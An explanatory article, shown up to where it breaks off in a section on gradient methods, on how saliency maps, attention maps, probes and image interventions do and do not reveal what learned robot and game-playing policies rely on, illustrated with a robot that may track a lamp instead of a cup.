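# Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations for learned visuomotor policies

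## What is a learned visuomotor policy, and what would show what it relies on?

A learned visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns images into motor actions. It may turn video game frames into joystick moves, images from a camera behind a windscreen into steering angles, or images from a camera on a robot's wrist into small shifts of the gripper. Many robot policies also take in the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. The network learns the rule connecting images to actions during training, and its up to several billion numerical parameters can't simply be read to find that rule. Researchers therefore make pictures of what the policy responds to. A saliency map is a heat map over the input image that scores each region's importance for the action. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed image that would have led to a different action.

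Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up a cup, and all its training demonstrations were recorded at one desk, always with a lamp beside the cup. The trained policy nearly always succeeds at that desk. It may have learned to find the cup, or it may have learned to find the lamp and close the gripper a hand's breadth to the left, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. The success rate at that desk doesn't show which. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) motivates explanations with nearly the same case, in which a robot might grasp by the object's real position and shape, or by a fixture or lighting condition that happened to go with it.

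### Learning from demonstrations and from reward

At each time step, the policy receives an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. For a robot arm, the observation contains one or more images, the joint positions and the instruction. Imitation learning trains the policy on demonstrations, adjusting its parameters until the human operator's actions become probable given what the cameras recorded. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy trained this way on 970,000 robot episodes. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on reward and needs no operator. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to favour actions that increase the discounted sum of future rewards. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes this process for agents that play Atari games.

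Robot developers increasingly combine the two kinds of training. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) studies reinforcement learning on top of OpenVLA, and in *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations, failed episodes and autonomous runs by earlier policies. The lamp problem remains because both kinds of training score only actions and their results, so a policy that finds the lamp scores as well as one that finds the cup wherever the lamp and cup stand together.

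### Three kinds of policy

The smallest policies in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide learned filters over an image and pass the results through a few more layers. Atrey and colleagues trained such networks on the games Breakout and Amidar. These networks output a list of scores, or logits, which the agent uses to select its next move. Networks that steer a car can have a similar structure but output a single number, the steering angle.

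A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a much larger network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web, and is then trained further to output movements. OpenVLA divides its image into 256 small squares, called patches, and feeds one vector per patch to a language model, in one sequence with the words of the instruction. A language model outputs tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, so movements must be encoded as tokens too. Each OpenVLA action is seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position and orientation and its opening. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token, replacing the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary. To reach for the cup, the model predicts these tokens one after another, producing about six actions a second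 on one graphics card.

More recent VLAs generate movement differently. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes the now common design, in which features from the vision-language model guide a separate decoder that works by diffusion or by its close relative, flow matching. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built an early one. Their decoder outputs a chunk of 50 future actions at once. It starts from random noise A and repeats a simple update,

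A ← A + δ · v(A, o),

ten times with δ = 0.1, where o is the observation and v is a learned direction of change. In training, the designers mixed recorded actions with noise in varying proportions and taught the network the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. After ten updates the noise has become a smooth motion, which the robot can follow at up to 50 commands a second.

The two kinds of VLA are not sharply separated. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents a variant of OpenVLA that replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers directly. A newer family, the world action model, predicts how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports for NVIDIA that the company's GR00T 2, a world action model, averaged 71% success over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each. When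 a task has only one demonstration, every object on the desk appears near the cup in all of that task's data, so only what the model learned earlier can make it rely on the cup rather than the lamp.

### How a policy differs from an image classifier

Most explanation methods began with classifiers, which map one image to one label. A classifier gives each label a score, and a saliency map can show which pixels raise the score for "cup". A robot's movement is a set of continuous numbers with no such score, so researchers have to define one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, average the actions in a chunk and measure the result along its own direction. Agrawal and colleagues add up the squared outputs of the decoder over all its refinement steps. Both choices are reasonable, but they may highlight different pixels. A flow-matching decoder also starts from random noise, so the same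 image can produce different movements on two runs. Comparing an original image with an altered one therefore requires the same noise in both runs.

Several cameras may show the same lamp, so hiding it in one image may leave it visible in another. π0, for example, uses two or three images per robot, often including wrist views. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that some of their weaker results on a two-camera benchmark arose because the policy compensated by using the other camera view.

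Each action a policy takes also changes the scene, and so changes the next image it receives. A run with this feedback is called a closed-loop rollout. Evo-1, the small VLA that Agrawal and colleagues examined, predicts 50 actions at a time and on one benchmark carries out the first 15 before it takes a new image. Suppose the lamp pulls the gripper two centimetres off course. The next image then shows the gripper in a place that few demonstrations contain, and the next movement may be worse because of this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Black and colleagues point out that high-quality demonstrations seldom contain mistakes and so do not teach recovery from them, which is partly why they also train on lower-quality recordings. A policy that has learned to recover may correct the two centimetres in the next chunk, in which case the lamp's influence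 does not appear in the success rate.

### Four claims about the lamp

"The policy relies on the lamp" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The network encodes the lamp | A simple readout of the network's internal vectors recovers the lamp's position, and follows when the lamp moves while cup and arm stay still |
| The network attends to the lamp | The network's attention weights are high on the patches that show the lamp |
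| The predicted action depends on the lamp | Changing the lamp in the image, with everything else fixed, changes the action |
| Task success depends on the lamp | Changing the lamp throughout closed-loop rollouts changes how often the robot gets the cup |

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from the internal vectors of a trained network. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) probes seven VLAs for the physical properties of objects and counts a property as decodable when the probe does better than chance. A probe for the lamp's position would probably pass this test on the desk recordings, but the result would prove little because the lamp's position there can be inferred from the cup's.

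In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a readout can mislead. They fitted one to SmolVLA, a small VLA, to estimate how far a drawer was open. On ordinary recordings, its average error was 5.6 millimetres. When they changed the drawer's opening but kept the arm's pose fixed, the estimate changed by only 18% of the true change. For a faucet's angle, the figure was 2%. The arm and drawer move together in ordinary recordings, so a readout can estimate the opening from the arm's pose. The weak response may also come partly from the unfamiliar combinations of arm pose and drawer opening. The contrast between accuracy on ordinary recordings and weak response to controlled changes did not recur for a freely placed mug, where the readout was already off by 128 millimetres on ordinary recordings.

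A policy can encode information accurately without using it to act. When Zhao and colleagues painted over the target object in the input of π0.5, a successor of π0, the resulting change in the vectors that lead to the action grew through the early and middle layers, then shrank in the late ones, so evidence about the object partly weakened before the output. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) object that probing studies in general show what information a network holds but not whether it uses that information to act.

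A transformer, the type of network inside a VLA, uses attention to move information between positions in its sequence. Each position takes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, and an attention map displays the weights. High weights on the lamp do not prove that it steers the arm. Low weights do not rule it out either, since information can travel indirectly through other positions. Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's action tokens from reading the image patches, and the policy still completed 44% of the tasks in one set, compared with 75.5% without the block. When they also cut the exchange between image and words, success fell to zero. The instruction's tokens had probably picked up visual information and passed it on. A lamp could steer the arm by that route even if the map from action to image showed low weights on it.

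Zhao and colleagues changed how the late layers of π0.5 combine their updates. This made the action vectors about one and a half times as sensitive to the target object (0.087 against 0.056 on their scale) and raised the object's share of the gradient-based saliency for the final action, but the attention maps stayed almost the same. Two policies with nearly identical attention maps can therefore differ in how much they depend on the object. The result does not show that attention misleads in an ordinary policy, because the researchers did not alter attention itself.

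Finding out whether the action depends on the lamp requires changing the lamp and comparing the policy's actions before and after. This deliberate change is called an intervention. Its result applies only to the change made, since a policy may ignore a lamp that turns from green to red and still follow one that moves. Atrey and colleagues warn that crude changes, such as a blurred or grey patch, produce images the environment could never generate, for which the network's output may have no clear meaning.

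A changed action and a failed task are different findings, and measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other. Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of ranking patches, their own and one that averages raw attention. In a single-step test over 50 simulated tasks, hiding the top fifth of the patches by the attention ranking changed the predicted action slightly more (a distance of 15.1 against 14.8). In closed-loop rollouts, their own ranking had the larger effect. The success rate was 6.6% when they hid the top 30% of patches by their own ranking, and 17% or 30.6% when they used the attention ranking, depending on which layers they averaged. They had tuned their method on closed-loop success and left the attention method at its published settings, which may explain part of the reversal.

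Physical tests can also mislead because a moved object may get in the robot's way. If someone moves the real lamp into the arm's path, the robot may knock it over and miss the cup even though the lamp's image never changed a command. The robot then fails because the policy ignores the lamp, not because the policy relies on the lamp's image. Editing only the camera images tests whether that image affects the commands without putting an obstacle in the arm's path.

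### Faithful and plausible explanations

A saliency map for the cup task colours the frame, for example red over the cup and blue over the wall. Different methods compute the colours from attention weights, from gradients or from the effect of hiding regions. A counterfactual image is a realistic version of the frame, changed as little as possible to make the policy choose a different action. If moving the lamp ten centimetres to the right, with the cup left in place, makes the gripper head ten centimetres further right, the image shows the lamp's influence more directly than any saliency map.

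In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which are easily confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output, which for a visuomotor policy means how well it matches what the action depends on. If the arm's movement depends on the lamp, a saliency map that highlights the cup is plausible but unfaithful. An engineer might well dismiss the faithful map, which highlights the lamp, as a bug.

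Something close to that second case occurs in real maps. Agrawal and colleagues found bright spots in the corners of their images, where there was nothing relevant to the task. They attribute the spots to a known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If they are right, the spots are faithful, although they give a viewer no information about the corner of the desk.

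Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language-processing models, conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell which explanation was true would not need one. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, and call for judging faithfulness by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and range of inputs. No one can observe the underlying process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

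### What people want the pictures for

An engineer debugging the cup robot wants to know why the gripper drifted in one particular frame. A faithful explanation of that single action is enough, and even an unreliable saliency map has some value if it prompts the engineer to move the lamp and see whether the gripper still drifts.

Approving a policy for use requires more evidence. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a robot being considered for handling glassware or containers of a reactive substance after a high success rate in training, where its next failure could crush an object. The person approving it needs to know whether it will still succeed on other desks, with other lamps or none, and a handful of saliency maps from the original desk provides little evidence of that. A plausible explanation can also do the most harm at this stage. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes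 a convincing explanation of a model's prediction for the model's actual reasoning, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

After an accident, an investigator can rerun the network on the recorded images with and without the lamp and see whether the command changes, provided the log also contains the joint positions, the instruction and, for a flow-matching policy, the random noise. It is harder to tell whether the cup would have stayed intact without the lamp, because a different command would have led to images that no camera recorded.

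## What does a picture of the policy's attention show?

An attention map is the easiest picture of a VLA to make. The network computes attention weights whenever it produces an action, so a researcher only has to extract them and overlay them on the camera image. The result looks like a record of where the robot was looking, and papers often present it that way. The accuracy of that interpretation depends on what the weights do inside the network and on how the researcher combined several thousand sets of them into one picture.

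### From weights to colours

In each layer of a transformer, every position in the sequence holds a vector. The layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update action token i, the layer compares the token's query with the key of each position j and converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and m runs over every position the token may read: the image patches, the words of the instruction and often other action tokens. The weights are positive and sum to one. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values,

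o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j,

and adds it to its own vector. The map shows only the weights α, and the values v appear nowhere in it.

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and one action takes seven tokens, so a single movement produces 7,168 sets of weights over the 256 image patches. A decoder that refines its actions from noise produces further sets, because it computes attention again at each denoising step. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies policies with 16 action tokens and ten denoising steps, so every head in every layer produces 160 sets.

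To make one picture from these weights, the researcher chooses layers and heads, averages over them and over the action tokens and denoising steps, and keeps only the weights on patches. The remaining weights are placed in the patches' original grid, which is 16 by 16 for OpenVLA. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the camera image and colours it.

Keeping only the patches hides how much of the attention went to the image. Averaging over layers weights every layer equally, whether or not the action depends on it. Enlarging the grid adds detail that the network never computed. Agrawal and colleagues' method also ends in a 16 by 16 grid for each camera, and they interpolate the pixels between cell centres. If a bright area seems to follow the outline of the cup, that outline comes from the photograph underneath.

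### One head, or an average with the mean removed

In *AimBot*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw a line and a cross-hair on the camera images to show where the gripper is pointing, then fine-tune policies on these images. To test whether this improves the robot's spatial awareness, they display the attention weights of head 11 in layer 1 of OpenVLA-OFT, the variant of OpenVLA with continuous outputs. They sum the weights from the action positions to each image patch and enlarge the resulting map. The bright areas cluster on the task's objects when the policy is trained with the marks, but scatter over the scene when it is trained without them.

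That is one head out of 1,024, and it sits close to the input, with some thirty layers after it. Both policies started from the same pretrained network, so the head has probably kept a similar role in each. But a picture of one head can't show whether the other 1,023 changed in the same direction, or whether the action depends on this head.

Dai and colleagues have much better evidence for their claim than the heat map, which illustrates their results but adds little to them. In 150 trials on a real robot with three kinds of policy, failures fell from 60 to 24, and failures from a misplaced grasp fell from 22 to 7. On a set of long simulated tasks, π0 succeeded 91.0% of the time with correct marks, 85.2% with no marks, and 77.4% with marks that were scrambled in both training and testing. π0 did worse with scrambled marks than with none, so it must have been using them.

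Yu and colleagues average over heads, action tokens, denoising steps and layers, so there is no concern about a hand-picked head. They then scale each map so that its values sum to one and subtract the policy's mean map over 100 reference frames. They discard the negative values, divide by the 99th percentile, cap the values at one and raise them to the power 0.6. This processing is meant to bring out attention that varies with the content of the scene, and it is sensible for that purpose.

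Subtracting the mean attention map would be a poor choice for the robot with the lamp. Suppose the lamp's patch takes 10% of the image attention in every frame, while the cup's patch takes 3% in this frame and 1% on average. Subtracting the mean leaves zero for the lamp and two percentage points for the cup, and rescaling then makes the cup the brightest thing in the picture. If a policy always attended to the same irrelevant fixture, the map would look clean because the fixture would be missing from it.

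Dividing each map by its own 99th percentile also removes the difference between a policy that attends strongly to the image and one that barely does. Raising the scaled values to the power of 0.6 then brings a value at a tenth of the maximum up to a quarter of full brightness. The difference maps in the paper subtract these display values, so a red patch does not mean that one policy gave the patch more weight in absolute terms.

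Yu and colleagues report how attention divides among image, text and action positions, which a heat map of the image alone would not show. Of three policies they compare, only the one built on a purely visual network gives the image the largest share. The one built on an image generator gives most to text, and the one built on a vision-language model gives most to the action tokens. Yu and colleagues are more careful than most in their conclusions. They say that the maps and shares "describe where attention goes", and they base their case for the training method on success rates.

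Other papers draw conclusions about how the policy works directly from the picture. *LiLa-WAM* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a small world action model that receives its task as a single vector instead of text. In its maps, the task vector attends to the objects involved in the task, while the action tokens attend to the arm and gripper. The paper interprets this as a division of labour. In a second set of maps, one per layer, for a task with a small fan, the action tokens attend mainly to the fan. Both descriptions may be right for the frames and layers they cover, but then the division of labour depends partly on which frames and layers are shown. This policy also compresses its image patches into 64 tokens before the action tokens read them, and each of the 64 can combine content from the whole image. Any map of the action tokens' attention therefore has to trace the weights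 back through that compression.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Researchers used attention for control well before VLAs, at first by building it into the policy as a bottleneck. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained such agents on 57 Atari games. A convolutional network turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, with a key and a value at each. Each of four attention heads uses a query to weight the 540 positions and returns the weighted sum of their values as one vector. The part of the agent that chooses the move receives these four vectors, the queries, and the previous move and reward, but no other information about the screen.

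A weight of zero therefore means that nothing stored at that position reaches the decision in that step, which isn't guaranteed in a VLA. In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention moves ahead along corridors the player might take. In Space Invaders, it falls on empty points beside the ship, and the agent moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. Mott and colleagues point out that methods that blur parts of the image can't reveal when an agent acts on the absence of something like this.

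They also tested the maps, which many later papers do not do. In four games they set to zero every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum, and the agents played as well as before, so they did not need the faint areas of the map. In the diving game Seaquest they painted a fish into the frames at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired, and when the fish did not disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. Finally, they blurred the image at one point after another and measured the change in the agent's output. The points where blurring changed the output most matched the attention map well.

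The fish experiment shows that the agent's actions depend on the fish and that its attention falls on the fish. It doesn't show that the attention caused the agent to fire, since an agent with no attention mechanism might have fired too. The blurring test connects the map to the behaviour more directly. These agents compute both a move and an estimate of future reward, and in this test one head mainly affected the move while another mainly affected the estimate. Attention on the score display, which Mott and colleagues observed in many games, may therefore have had little to do with the choice of move.

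The bottleneck also comes after a convolutional stage whose memory passes information to neighbouring grid positions from one frame to the next. After ten frames, the vector at a bright position can therefore hold information from ten positions away. Mott and colleagues say that the maps may be incomplete.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, had already addressed this kind of doubt. They trained a network with built-in attention to steer from camera images, using 16 hours of driving from three datasets. Some of the highlighted regions influenced the steering and some were spurious, so they grouped the attention into blobs, masked each blob in turn and kept only those whose removal changed the predicted steering. The filtered maps had fewer highlighted regions.

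This scheme uses attention only to select candidate regions, and masking to determine which ones to keep. That is a modest and defensible use of attention weights, but it can miss important regions in two ways. The scheme never tests a region with low attention, even if the steering depends heavily on it. And if two lane markings carry the same information, hiding either one may not change the steering, so the scheme can discard both.

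### Why a large weight can have a small effect

A patch's attention weight doesn't determine its contribution to o_i on its own, because the formula multiplies the weight by the patch's value vector. Suppose an action token gives the lamp's patch a weight of 0.6 and the cup's patch a weight of 0.1, but the lamp's value vector has length 0.1 and the cup's has length 5. The lamp then contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the cup one of length 0.5, about eight times as long, even though the lamp is brighter on the attention map. Even a long vector may not affect the action, since later layers can cancel it or be insensitive to its direction.

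Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to put weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. Positions with no content of their own can become important, as Shi and colleagues found in π0.5. When they stopped its action tokens from attending to the words of the instruction, average success fell by 1.3 points. When they blocked only the start marker and the newline that surround the instruction, it fell by 8.5 points, and by 36 points on the longest tasks. Those two positions can attend to the image and the words before the action tokens attend to them, so they have probably picked up information from both.

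Connections with low attention weights can also matter. In Yang and colleagues' policy, the visual tokens gave little weight to the action tokens at every denoising step, yet cutting that connection lowered average success over ten tasks from 70.0% to 64.8%. A map of the weights would have given no reason to expect this drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that many weak connections together carry the information. If the connection was already cut during training, the drop reflects what the policy could learn without it, and is weaker evidence of how the finished policy uses the connection.

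The most serious problem is that the network mixes information between patches. The map colours each patch's original square in the photograph, but by the middle of the network, the vector at that position also contains information from the rest of the image. A bright square over the lamp therefore no longer means that the action token is receiving information about the lamp.

Darcet and colleagues (2023) documented an extreme form of this in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In several large vision transformers, a small number of patches had vectors far longer than the rest. These patches lay mostly in areas that closely resembled their surroundings, such as plain background. A simple classifier was worse at recovering a patch's position or pixels from a long vector than from an ordinary one, but better at identifying the subject of the whole image. The networks had evidently reused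 uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues gave the networks extra tokens for storage, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became much cleaner.

Suppose an empty corner of the image lights up in a robot's attention map because the network stores a summary there. Painting over that corner should change the robot's movement little, because the pixels there never mattered and the network can store its summary in another dull patch. But preventing the action tokens from reading that position inside the network could change the movement a great deal. The bright spot shows where the network stores information, so an engineer who wants to know whether the robot depends on something in that part of the scene needs the result of the painting test.

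### Is attention explanation?

The general dispute over attention weights began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks that read a passage, weight its words by attention and return a label or an answer. They argued that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as the effect of deleting a word, and very different weights should produce different outputs. The correlations were mostly weak, and for many passages they could find a quite different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to see why the original weights should count as the reason for it.

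Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting mainly that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free to vary. A trained network computes its weights from the same parameters as everything else, and would never compute a set constructed afterwards for one passage. As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to make the same predictions with different weights, and found that how far the weights could diverge depended on the dataset. They also gave the weights to a simpler model as a guide to which words matter. The ordinary weights helped it more than the contrived ones did, so they contained information about the task. On some of the datasets, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain.

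They also had a point about definitions. Jain and Wallace's argument counts against the claim that the weights are the one true explanation of a prediction, but much less against the claim that they are one of several explanations.

A robot policy has to work in scenes it did not see in training. Attention weights on the lamp and weights on the cup might lead to the same command on the original desk, but they would lead to different commands if the lamp were moved. Two sets of weights are therefore not interchangeable just because they give identical outputs on familiar images, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. But their reply only removes an argument against attention maps and does not supply one in favour. Defenders of the maps still have to worry about cases like the altered version of π0.5 that Zhao and colleagues built, which has nearly the same attention maps as the original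 but a different sensitivity to the target object. Both sides in 2019 were also arguing about networks with a single attention step, which are closer to the Atari agents than to a VLA with dozens of layers.

### Checking the maps against the robot's behaviour

Shi and colleagues compared attention maps with interventions on the same policies. They ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tabletop tasks. Three sets vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth has long tasks, usually with two stages. For the long tasks, they averaged the attention from action tokens to patches at each time step. The simulator supplied the exact outlines of the robot and the relevant objects.

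Three scores measure how well the attention overlaps with the robot and relevant objects. The peak-hit rate is the share of frames in which the brightest patch lies on the robot or a relevant object, and it was 96.0% for OpenVLA and 63.5% for π0.5. The attention mass is the share of all image attention that falls in that region, and it was higher for π0.5 (63.3%) than for OpenVLA (58.8%). The third score takes the brightest tenth of the patches and divides their overlap with the region by the total area they cover together. It was 0.20 for OpenVLA and 0.22 for π0.5.

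The last figures are less bad than they seem. If the robot and objects cover 30% of the patches, the brightest tenth can score at most one third, even when all of it lies inside that region. A larger region gets a higher score even from patches chosen at random. This partly explains why Shi and colleagues found more overlap with the robot and objects together than with the objects alone, and it weakens their conclusion that attention goes to the whole area of interaction.

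The attention maps follow the task. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove in the first half of the run to the pot in the second. OpenVLA seems better grounded than π0.5 when judged by the brightest patch in each map, since π0.5's brightest patch lies on something irrelevant more than a third of the time.

The interventions on attention, which Shi and colleagues call knockouts, give a different impression from the maps. A knockout sets the score for a chosen connection to minus infinity before the exponential, which makes its weight zero, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Blocking the action tokens from reading the image lowered π0.5's average success over the four sets from 96.9% to 1.0%. OpenVLA, which can probably still get visual information through the instruction, fell from 70.5% to 23.4%. Blocking the action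 tokens from reading the text lowered π0.5's success by only 13.8 points but reduced OpenVLA's to zero. π0.5's actions therefore depended more completely on reading the image directly, even though its map was the less convincing one. Blocking π0.5's action tokens from reading the image around a single depth of the network cut success on the long tasks to 4%, but an average over all layers gives that depth no more prominence than any other.

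A failure after a knockout may come from a corrupted signal as well as from a missing one. In π0.5, preventing the image and the words from exchanging information before the action tokens read them reduced success on the long tasks from 93.5% to zero. When Shi and colleagues kept that block and also stopped the action tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. Removing more information can't have helped by itself. More likely, the first block left the text positions with vectors unlike any from training, and reading them disrupted the action. Shi and colleagues accept part of this and warn against equating such failures with those a policy would suffer in unfamiliar surroundings.

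Their remaining experiment changes only the camera images. They hid the target object, the gripper, the whole robot or the background throughout each run, and filled the masked area with the surrounding colour, black or a coarse mosaic. The table gives the loss in average success over the four sets, in percentage points. Without masking, average success was 86.6% for π0.5, 69.5% for OpenVLA and 96.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0.5 started from a lower success rate than in the knockout experiment, so the losses in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

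| What the mask hid, and the fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, surrounding colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target object, black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| Gripper, surrounding colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper, black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot, surrounding colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Whole robot, black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| Robot except gripper, surrounding colour | 7 | 47 | 5 |
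| Background, black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background, mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The attention maps broadly identified what the policies relied on. They put most of the weight on the robot and the target object, and hiding either one greatly hurt the performance of both policies whose maps Shi and colleagues scored. The maps were much less informative about which mattered more. OpenVLA lost 69 points, nearly its whole score, when the robot was hidden and 48 when the target was, while π0.5 lost more when the target was hidden. A peak-hit rate that counts the robot and objects together can't show this difference, because it is the same whether the brightest patch is on the arm or the cup.

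Shi and colleagues describe OpenVLA's dependence on the visible robot as brittle and count it among the policy's visual shortcuts. That seems harsh, because OpenVLA receives no joint positions and can locate the arm only from the image. Any policy with those inputs would struggle once the arm disappeared. The 47-point loss with the gripper still in view looks more like a shortcut, although an image of a gripper floating in the air is also unlike anything in the training data.

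The choice of fill matters nearly as much as the choice of region. Filling the gripper with the surrounding colour lowered π0.5's score by 53 points, while painting it black lowered the score by 7. A black silhouette still shows where the gripper is, so the policy apparently relies on the gripper's position and hardly on its appearance. The attention map of the original frame can't show this difference because it is the same in both cases. The background results were similar. Between 37% and 41% of the image attention fell outside the robot and objects. Blacking out the background lowered scores by at least 25 points, but the mosaic, which keeps the rough layout, lowered them by at most 8.

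The strangest results came from tests that hid the target object. With the object painted over in the surrounding colour, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely on nine of the ten long tasks but succeeded in every run of the tenth. X-VLA, another policy in the study, had a success rate of 94.2% on the set of tasks that vary the objects, compared with 98.6% when nothing was hidden. The paint may have left a visible trace of the object. If it didn't, these policies were reaching for the place where the object usually stands, and an attention map with a bright spot on the object would have wrongly suggested that they relied on seeing it.

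## What do gradients say about which pixels matter?

A gradient reflects the network's whole computation, from pixel to motor command, whereas an attention map leaves out whatever the network does with information after the attention step. If a is a steering angle and x_p is the brightness of pixel p, the gradient ∂a/∂x_p is the rate at which the angle changes as that pixel gets brighter and every other pixel stays the same. Training software already computes gradients for the network's parameters by working backwards through the layers, and one further step backwards gives the gradient for every pixel at once. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient makes the simplest gradient-based saliency map.

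### Choosing a number to differentiate

A steering network has one output and therefore one such map. A robot policy that predicts 50 actions of seven numbers each has 350, so the researcher first has to reduce the outputs to a single number y. Adding them up lets a push to the left cancel a later push to the right. Adding their squares avoids that, but the gradient is then

∂y/∂x_p = Σ_k 2 a_k · ∂a_k/∂x_p,

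and each output a_k counts in proportion to its present size. Suppose the gripper is moving straight ahead and its sideways output is zero. The lamp's pixels then get no credit for sideways movement, however strongly they affect it. Zhao and colleagues' measure for π0.5, the average action along its own direction, has the same gap.

When a policy picks its action from a list, the researcher has to differentiate the logit of the chosen option instead of the action itself. OpenVLA's command, for example, jumps from one bin to the next, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jacobian saliency uses logit gradients for game agents. Atrey and colleagues trace the method to 2016 work by Wang and colleagues, who computed the gradients of an agent's logits with respect to a stack of input frames. The chosen action's logit can rise or fall without changing the action, as long as it stays the highest.

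### From gradients to maps

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, x_p · ∂y/∂x_p. For a linear network, y = Σ_p w_p x_p, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output, whereas the gradient alone is w_p for every image. For nonlinear networks, the product only approximates the pixel's contribution. It gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if the policy depends on that pixel being black.

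Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by also setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero. This makes the saliency maps much cleaner, but they no longer show the true gradient of the output.

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps A^k, each a coarse grid that records where one learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient over the Z positions of each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

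α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Software enlarges L to the size of the image. The final ReLU suits a classifier, where people want to see the evidence for a class such as "cup". If y is a steering angle and positive means left, the ReLU keeps the regions that push the car left and erases those that push it right, so the researcher needs a second map with the sign of y reversed.

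### What a gradient leaves out

A gradient describes how a network's output responds to pixel changes small enough for the response to be linear. Moving a lamp ten centimetres changes hundreds of pixels by large amounts, and over that range the response may curve or change abruptly, so the gradient may not predict the effect.

The gradient nearly vanishes where an output is saturated. If an agent gives a move a probability of 0.999, the derivative of that probability with respect to the move's logit is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the saliency map fades when the agent is most certain. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this, but units inside the network can also saturate, and so can the policy when two cues are present and either is enough to determine its action.

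A large gradient can also mislead. The calculation assumes each pixel can change independently, and the change that alters the output fastest is often a fine speckle that no camera would record. A policy's output may be very sensitive to speckle on the wall but unaffected by a new coat of paint, a poster or a shadow there.

Two common remedies average many gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the methods already in use for agents. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two images, which helps with saturation. But they depend on the choice of reference, and the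 robot would never see the dimmed frames along the path.

### Game agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They found plain gradients too noisy to help much with debugging and preferred guided backpropagation. They judged the maps by eye and called a highlight stable if it appeared in most frames of a video, so their ranking mainly reflects plausibility.

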